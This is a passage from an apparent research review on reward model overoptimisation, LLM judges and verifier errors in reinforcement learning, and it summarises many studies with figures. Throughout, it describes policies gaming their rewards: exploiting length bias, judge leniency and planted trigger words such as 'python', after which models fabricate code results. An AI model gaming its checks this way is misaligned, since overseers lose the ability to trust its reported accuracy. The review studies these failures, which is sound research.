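Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise in the 1,000-patch example. It makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues estimate it from the difference between the two initial slopes. Causal Goodhart looks similar in the data. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, even though lengthening an answer does not make it more informative.

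In extremal Goodhart, a pattern from the fitting data breaks down outside the range of that data, as in the example of 1,000-word answers. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly responsible for b, and so for the fall. If they are right, larger reward models have a smaller b because the patterns they learn hold over a wider range.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a policy actively manipulates the reward model. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" considers its own models too weak to do this, and warns that its formulas may break down once models can.

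Very large errors in a reward model could let a policy earn high reward without improving, even if it stays close to the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared light-tailed errors, in which extreme values become rare very quickly, with heavy-tailed ones, in which they do not. With light tails, loosening the KL penalty allows the best policy to reach any level of true reward, but with heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that this can happen however small the KL limit is.

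Suppose that most outputs score around 1, but one in a million scores 10,000 by mistake. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time has an average score above 100, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats, so a KL limit would do little to prevent it. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, so this problem probably does not explain Gao's curves, but it could arise with future sources of reward.

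### Larger policies

The simple argument that verifiers fall behind implies that a stronger policy will exploit a given reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimising policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model.

The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimise more. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy even stayed closer to its starting point over the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and suggest that a larger policy may just be a better model of the human-written answers it first learned to imitate.

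This counts against the claim that exploitation grows automatically with the policy's strength. The reward model is still less useful for a stronger policy, which improves less for the same risk. The comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by 2026 standards.

Other evidence is mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed reward functions and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which would be easy to miss in a study of only two model sizes.

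In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They saw the same rise and fall, but the policy with 6.9 billion parameters was less prone to overoptimisation than the smallest, with 1 billion, which began to overoptimise almost at once. Under these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger reward model too. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a strong policy faces a weak, separate verifier.

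*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that case. It trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, checked their answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini credited more criteria that a panel of reference models rejected. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes, which fits Gao's result.

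Raychev and colleagues provide the best recent evidence to the contrary, with larger policies peaking earlier. Against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run. But the largest policy also reached the highest peak, and against a verdict-only judge the larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the largest policy may have peaked early because it moved away from its starting point faster.

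A policy's size alone is a poor predictor of how much it will exploit its reward, since the task matters as well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports results for 11 models trained in three environments. Larger models exploited the reward less in a simulated therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) and more when giving advice on actions (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that increasing the policy from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had mixed effects, while the depth of exploitation varied with the judge's accuracy.

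### How much a fixed set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple rule relating the amount of data to these improvements. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped a lot.

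Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that depends on the amount of data:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is the trained policy's average true reward minus the starting policy's. K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence allowed, and M is the number of comparisons. σ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible responses, so a large σ means there are much better responses to find. p is the chance that any response in the whole pool is a candidate answer to a given prompt. It roughly measures how far comparisons collected on some prompts help with others. If p is 0.01, a million comparisons give a pM of 10,000.

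The proof treats the two limits separately. For K, it starts from a policy that chooses responses without any information about their reward, so the reward has average μ and spread σ. By a standard inequality from information theory, changing the policy by K nats can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

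The bound in terms of M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the expected reward of those others is still μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for a given prompt. The best possible policy would therefore pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and its expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit applies to any use of the same comparisons, however the developers fit the reward model.

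With pM = 10,000, log(1 + 2pM) is about 9.90, and the data limit is σ√19.8, or about 4.45σ. To raise the limit by a tenth, the logarithm must grow 1.21-fold, to 11.98. That takes a pM of about 80,000, or eight times the data. Doubling the limit would take about 8 trillion times the data.

| pM | Data limit on the gain | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 0.55σ |
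| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 0.49σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 0.45σ |

The formula also gives the largest useful KL budget. At pM = 10,000, a budget above 9.9 nats cannot raise the limit, because the data have become the constraint. Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 9.9 nats at about 54,000 samples.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can get fairly close to the limit. Developers can learn the full ranking of a group of responses by comparing every pair, but M comparisons cover a group of only about √(2M) responses. This roughly halves the logarithm and, when the data and the KL budget are both large, reduces the gain by a factor of about √2.

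### Testing the limit

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The results were similar with noisy labels and with a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, though the fits were slightly worse with noisy labels.

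This is strong evidence for sharply diminishing returns and weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0 per cent for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, the square root fit slightly better. Each curve had two free constants, so the test checked the shape of the relationship but not its level. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, and the 4.45σ in the example is only illustrative.

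The theory makes the strong assumption that true rewards follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, whereas the gold scores for the four prompts that the researchers examined were lopsided. It also assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards, which rules out requesting new comparisons where the policy has begun to go wrong. Independence means that a comparison gives no information about similar responses that nobody compared. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to such responses, and every response in the experiment's final test was new, but the theory represents all of this with the single number p.

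The limit also does not show that a reward model gets worse as policies get stronger, because it contains no term for the policy's ability. It applies to the improvement over a starting policy, so a better-trained starting policy can begin at a higher μ and end up higher on the same number of comparisons. If that policy's responses are all similarly good, σ may be smaller and there will be less to gain. The experiment cannot show how a stronger policy would change the result, because all its responses came from one model and the researchers did not train a policy.

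### Frozen rewards that held up

The limit also does not imply that true reward falls. The proof that a policy can get close to this limit uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy trained against this proxy, the average true reward equals the average proxy reward, so excessive optimisation wastes effort but does not reduce true reward. In principle, a frozen reward model can be safe to optimise if its scores are right on average for the outputs the policy learns to produce.

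Two recent experiments came close to this on small models and tasks with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four other models to adjust a judge's scores to match the actual chance that an answer was correct. It then froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of the growing gap seen under overoptimisation.

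*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports longer runs with a frozen critic, a model that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. It found no significant change in ranking quality over 310 steps, but this finding covers only the runs that stayed healthy. When the researchers rewarded the policy with a continuous score from the critic, the early gains faded as the policy exploited a remaining length bias. With the uncorrected score, the policy's answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps.

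## Judge models facing stronger generators

Unlike a reward model, a judge model can reason through a problem in words before it labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect". This ought to help it judge answers unlike any in its training data.

### Checking without an answer key

The judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the generator's. *Variation in Verification* includes an example in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3. The judge, GPT-4o, also found that two of the six balls Bob might return would make the contents match, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

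Judges reject more correct answers as problems get harder. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, judges rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1 per cent of its false rejections, so such mistakes are a major cause but not the only one.

A judge that checks multiple-choice answers by solving the question itself and comparing results can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the judge picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own, and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With ten options it would be about 0.44, because a wrong answer would rarely match the judge's.

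### Fifteen models judging one another

The study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge. The 12 benchmarks contained 4,444 problems: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. From each set of 64, the researchers drew eight attempts for judging, four correct and four incorrect where possible. If a set had fewer than four of one kind, they used all of those and drew the rest from the other kind.

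Strong models tend to fail on harder problems than weak models do, which could distort a comparison of their errors. The researchers therefore measured true negative rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per generator, and they averaged the results over eight draws.

As generators improve, judges accept more of their answers, right or wrong. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same broad pattern in all three subject areas. Most judges accepted over 70 per cent of correct answers, and almost all correct answers from strong generators.

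The earlier filtering example used these two rates, but the stronger generator there also had fewer errors to remove. Even if both generators got half of their answers right, and the judge again accepted 95 per cent of correct answers, filtering would raise the share of correct answers to 75 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B but only to 53 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-32B is the stronger generator, but it also comes from the same developer as the judge, and judges tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. This leniency may exaggerate the drop for this pair, but it doesn't explain why judges from other families show a drop too. Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If a key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and so does the judge's decision to accept it. The researchers used several programs and two models to check whether answers matched the key, but these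 checks would not reveal a mistake in the key itself.

These were also static tests on problems with known answers. The researchers trained no generator against a judge, and their generators were separate models, not successive stages of one policy. Gupta and Joshi still consider it a hypothesis that verifiers with an answer key get worse as the policy trains. Their main evidence for it is this study, whose judges had no answer key.

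### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

The researchers think that weak models make surface-level errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

In one example, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but counted an odd sum as even and gave a probability of 100 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o's solution was otherwise tidy but missed the case where both people choose 2, giving 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B made the same mistake and accepted the answer, even though it had just solved the problem correctly.

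To test the explanation more widely, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that judges rely on such errors. A more direct test would be to add a contradiction to a wrong answer, or remove one, and check whether the verdict changes. GPT-4.1-mini is also a judge and may miss the better-hidden contradictions.

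When the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B solve each problem before judging the generator's solution, the judge's true negative rate still fell as generators got stronger. Solving the problem first should help if judges simply follow a generator's reasoning too readily. The judge may make some of the same mistakes when it works alone, or seeing the generator's answer may still influence it.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked three small judge models to assess answers from seven models, with and without the accompanying explanations. Explanations from the more accurate models tended to help the judges less in telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judges caught fewer of the wrong ones.

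The training method seems to matter as well as the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through their training. Judges who saw no explanation had accepted some of Tülu's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. When they saw the explanations, they caught 72 per cent of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60 per cent afterwards, though its size had not changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the model's explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. In a small human trial, 19 undergraduates were right 83.6 per cent of the time without explanations and 80.9 per cent with them.

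### Stronger judges

Judges can be improved too. In *Variation in Verification*, the models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but how much better depended on problem difficulty, measured by the average success rate of all 15 models.

Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough for a judge model to spot mistakes in another model's solution. On hard mathematics problems, with an average success rate of 20 to 30 per cent, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose slowly and roughly linearly with the share of problems the judge could solve, from around 0.70 for a judge that solved about half to 0.75 for one that solved about 80 per cent. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy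 differed by about 0.1.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters. For strong generators, neither judge produced a gain of more than about 10 percentage points. The researchers grouped problems by how often each generator solved them, so the small gains aren't simply due to strong generators making fewer errors. Filtering helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

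As generators got stronger, true negative rates also fell for a judge with 235 billion parameters and for two judges trained to reason at length. Unlike the ordinary judges, the reasoning judges were better at catching errors on easier problems. All of these results come from strengthening the generator while keeping the judge fixed, so they can't show what happens when both improve together. GPT-4o is also a poor example of a strong judge by late 2026.

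In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy, at 87.7 per cent, which means it misjudged about one proof in eight when right and wrong proofs counted equally. The weakest of the six models, Qwen3.5-35B, scored only about 11 percentage points lower. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 points more often than the frontier models. They sometimes repeated a flawed step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without saying so.

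Prompt wording mattered more than model size. A strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it made the model reject so many correct proofs. With 12 specialised prompts, a mid-sized open model caught nearly all of 140 known errors, but it also rejected up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then built a more balanced method that ran a judge 12 times with eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight runs approved it. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent.

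This is good evidence that many judges can find more errors than they usually report. It is weaker evidence on whether judges keep pace with stronger generators, because the main comparison was between judges, not between proofs from weaker and stronger models.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled all the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for agents, and found at least one success on 98.9 per cent of tasks. A perfect judge could therefore solve almost the whole benchmark just by choosing among existing attempts. Ordinary judges often give competing attempts the same score, partly because developers use only the most likely score and ignore the probabilities the judge assigns to the others.

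Suppose a judge gives one patch for the leap-day billing bug a 55 per cent chance of deserving a 4 and a 45 per cent chance of deserving a 5. It gives another patch the same 55 per cent chance of a 4, but a 45 per cent chance of a 3. If each patch receives its most likely score, both get a 4, although their average scores are 4.45 and 3.55. Using the averages would separate them without running the judge again, but it would not help if the judge gave the worse patch the higher average.

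### Judges that resemble the generator

A judge of the same generation as the policy may be equally capable but share its blind spots. If the judge solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the policy, the two answers will match and the judge will accept the wrong one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they used

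similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they chose independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, their similarity is about 0.39.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers without a key. After allowing for the models' real accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued since early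 2025, a judge as new as the policy it scores may be less independent of that policy than it seems.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results for judges from other model families. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much filtering answers with a judge would raise the share that were correct. The gain was largest when the judge came from a different family than the generator, and it shrank as the two models' own solutions became more similar. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. These results suggest that a stronger judge is worth using if it is not closely related to the generator.

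### Adding more judges

A panel of judges that decides by majority vote might cover one judge's blind spots, but only if the judges tend to err on different items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language-inference questions. Most of these asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

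effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate each panel would have been if its judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently.

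| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason first raised the correlation between them and cut the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Neither weighting the judges by accuracy nor choosing one from each model family helped much, and in each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the judges came from different developers. This is in some tension with Lu and colleagues' advice to look outside the family, though their study mostly used problems with more objective answers.

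Some of Kohli's questions are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

The correlation between judges' errors may be weaker on other kinds of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that frontier judges with similar overall scores made quite different mistakes when checking agents' work against detailed criteria. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when it judged code, but was more willing to accept partial reasoning in research tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 remained strict. These patterns come from reading the judges' mistakes and do not measure how many independent votes a panel of these judges would provide.

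A panel can also solve the problems itself instead of voting on verdicts. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, then selected the candidate that matched their most common answer. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method chose a correct answer for 17. Taking the most common answer among the generator's own 12 attempts got 11 right. The other 13 problems had no correct candidate, so no selection method could have scored higher than 17.

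This works well in mathematics because models that get a problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers. If two of five models find the right number and the other three each make a different mistake, the right number is still the most common answer. If the same five models had voted on whether a candidate answer was correct, the three mistaken ones could have outvoted the other two. Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Liu's whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, but for 14.3 per cent of questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge.

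The method needs short final answers that a program can match. Two correct patches for the leap-day bug may share little code, so judges would have to go back to reading them and voting. Even in mathematics, a panel cannot identify a correct answer this way if none of its members can find it.

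## Automatic tests, and which verifier errors damage training

Liu's panel did well in mathematics because a program could compare short final answers. On many tasks a program can replace the judge, and these are the strongest exception to the argument that verifiers fall behind. A program applies the same rule to every output, so a stronger model gains nothing by writing more persuasively. But the rule is usually narrower than what the designers want, and a model may learn to satisfy only the rule.

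### What a pass means

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a key. A response with a matching answer passes even if its reasoning is wrong, for example because two mistakes cancelled out.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass means the program behaved correctly on those inputs. If the only test for the leap-day billing bug renews a yearly plan, a patch that fixes yearly plans but breaks monthly ones will pass.

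A proof checker such as Lean requires every step of a proof to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that passes establishes a formal statement, but someone first had to translate the original problem into that statement. Suppose a translation error makes the theorem cover "every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever it claims about those numbers, and Lean will accept a trivial proof.

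### How often the checks are wrong

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, answer checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5 per cent were correct, usually because the checker had mishandled their language, formatting or notation.

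A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The key itself can also be wrong. In one study's collection of answers that a model had supposedly got wrong, 16.4 per cent were right.

Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. Measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell by as much as 28.9 per cent when researchers used 80 times as many tests. An automated search for incorrect patches that would pass the tests found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source projects.

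Tests can also be too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1 per cent of them for tests that could reject a valid solution. The 500 tasks in the Verified version came from those that passed this screening, yet a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject solutions depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

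With proof checkers, the errors are in the formal statements and the surrounding software. An audit of five Lean benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some of the flaws made problems too easy, for example by making a theorem vacuous, and others made problems impossible. Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the answers that passed its formal check were wrong.

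### How random errors weaken the learning signal

A checker's errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR), and an incorrect output earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two is J, the measure that Gupta and Joshi use to summarise a verifier:

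J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a share s of the policy's outputs is correct, the average reward is FPR + J × s. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, leaving J × (1 − s) for the average correct output and −J × s for the average incorrect one. A perfect checker would leave 1 − s and −s, so random errors shrink both to J times those values.

A test that accepts 90 per cent of correct patches and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7. If half of the policy's patches are correct, the average reward is 0.55. Subtracting that average leaves correct patches with +0.35 on average and incorrect ones with −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect test.

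GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the errors change too. This makes almost no difference when half of the patches are correct. But when only 5 per cent are correct, the same test leaves about 36 per cent of the original signal (assuming large groups of attempts), because the false positives add so much variation to the scores.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict the course of training. If p is the chance that the policy answers a prompt incorrectly, their simplest approximation is

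rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy improves. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is negative, the checker rewards incorrect outputs more often than correct ones and the policy gets worse. The policy also learns nothing from a prompt it always gets wrong, since 1 − p is then zero, however good the checker is.

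The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of new problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
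| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Training stopped helping at a J of about zero, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be because a policy that is mostly wrong gives a checker many more chances to make false positives, which add variation.

Rad and colleagues claim that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its final result. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Their own theory also limits the claim, because with a KL penalty the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

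### Why some models tolerate so much noise

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the rewards for 40 per cent of them, so that every wrong answer earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. Averaged over all the problems, J was 0.2. The model's best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was still 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent when all rewards were correct and about 5 per cent before training. When the researchers inverted half of the rewards, which makes J zero, training failed.

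Their next experiment makes this tolerance look less impressive. They stopped checking answers and rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined as its responses grew too long to finish. Lv and colleagues infer that the model had already learned most of the mathematics it needed in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly brought out useful habits of reasoning. If so, the experiment is little evidence of how well a model can learn something new from a noisy checker.

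Other models tolerate much less. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the questions had inverted rewards, although that error rate gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost the whole key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, apparently because they had learned the wrong answers.

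Some of Qwen's advantage may come from having trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, a mathematics model from the same Qwen generation could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found similar tolerance on tasks without such contamination, provided the model was already good at that kind of task. This limits what the literature as a whole can show, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

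### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random verifier errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, but if a checker accepts every output with some recognisable feature, training can make that feature more common. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker, introduced one error at a time, and trained two models against each version.

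| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct on new problems | OLMo3-7B, correct on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

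Both trigger words guaranteed a reward, but they led to different behavior. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Their accuracy stopped rising because every output passed, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and then made up its result.

A hypothetical example shows how this lowers accuracy. Suppose a policy's ordinary answers are correct 30 per cent of the time, while its code-like answers are correct 2 per cent of the time but always pass the verifier. Ordinary answers earn an average reward of 0.3 and code-like answers earn 1. Training will therefore replace the ordinary answers with code-like ones, and accuracy will fall from about 30 per cent towards 2 per cent.

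J does not predict this. The checker in the "python" experiment accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero, and the theory for random errors therefore predicts that accuracy never declines. If the word appeared in only 5 per cent of wrong answers at first, J would start at 0.95, which looks close to perfect. But the false positive rate was low at the start only because the policy had not yet learned to produce the word. Once almost every output contained it, J would be near zero.

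To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, Egashira and colleagues planted 51 three-word phrases, one per training run. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases associated with worse outputs caused collapse. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of outputs, and accuracy fell to about 2 per cent as the model began to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse outputs, but it appeared in only 5.9 per cent of outputs. It gradually disappeared during training, and accuracy reached about 89 per cent. Phrases associated with better outputs usually led to a plateau.

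Two other results count against judging a checker by its error rate. The checker that accepted near misses allowed numbers both above and below the correct one. When the researchers restricted it to near misses on one side, it made fewer errors but trained a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Another checker rejected every answer written in English and began with a false negative rate of almost 100 per cent. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

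Models are also less likely to exploit a verifier error that works only some of the time. When "python" worked 80 per cent of the time, Qwen's accuracy started to collapse and then recovered, and when it worked half the time, neither model exploited it. Qwen may have recovered because actually doing the arithmetic could eventually earn more than 80 per cent of the available reward. Using an exact checker on one step in ten also turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse took one step in two.

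### Do real checkers have such triggers?

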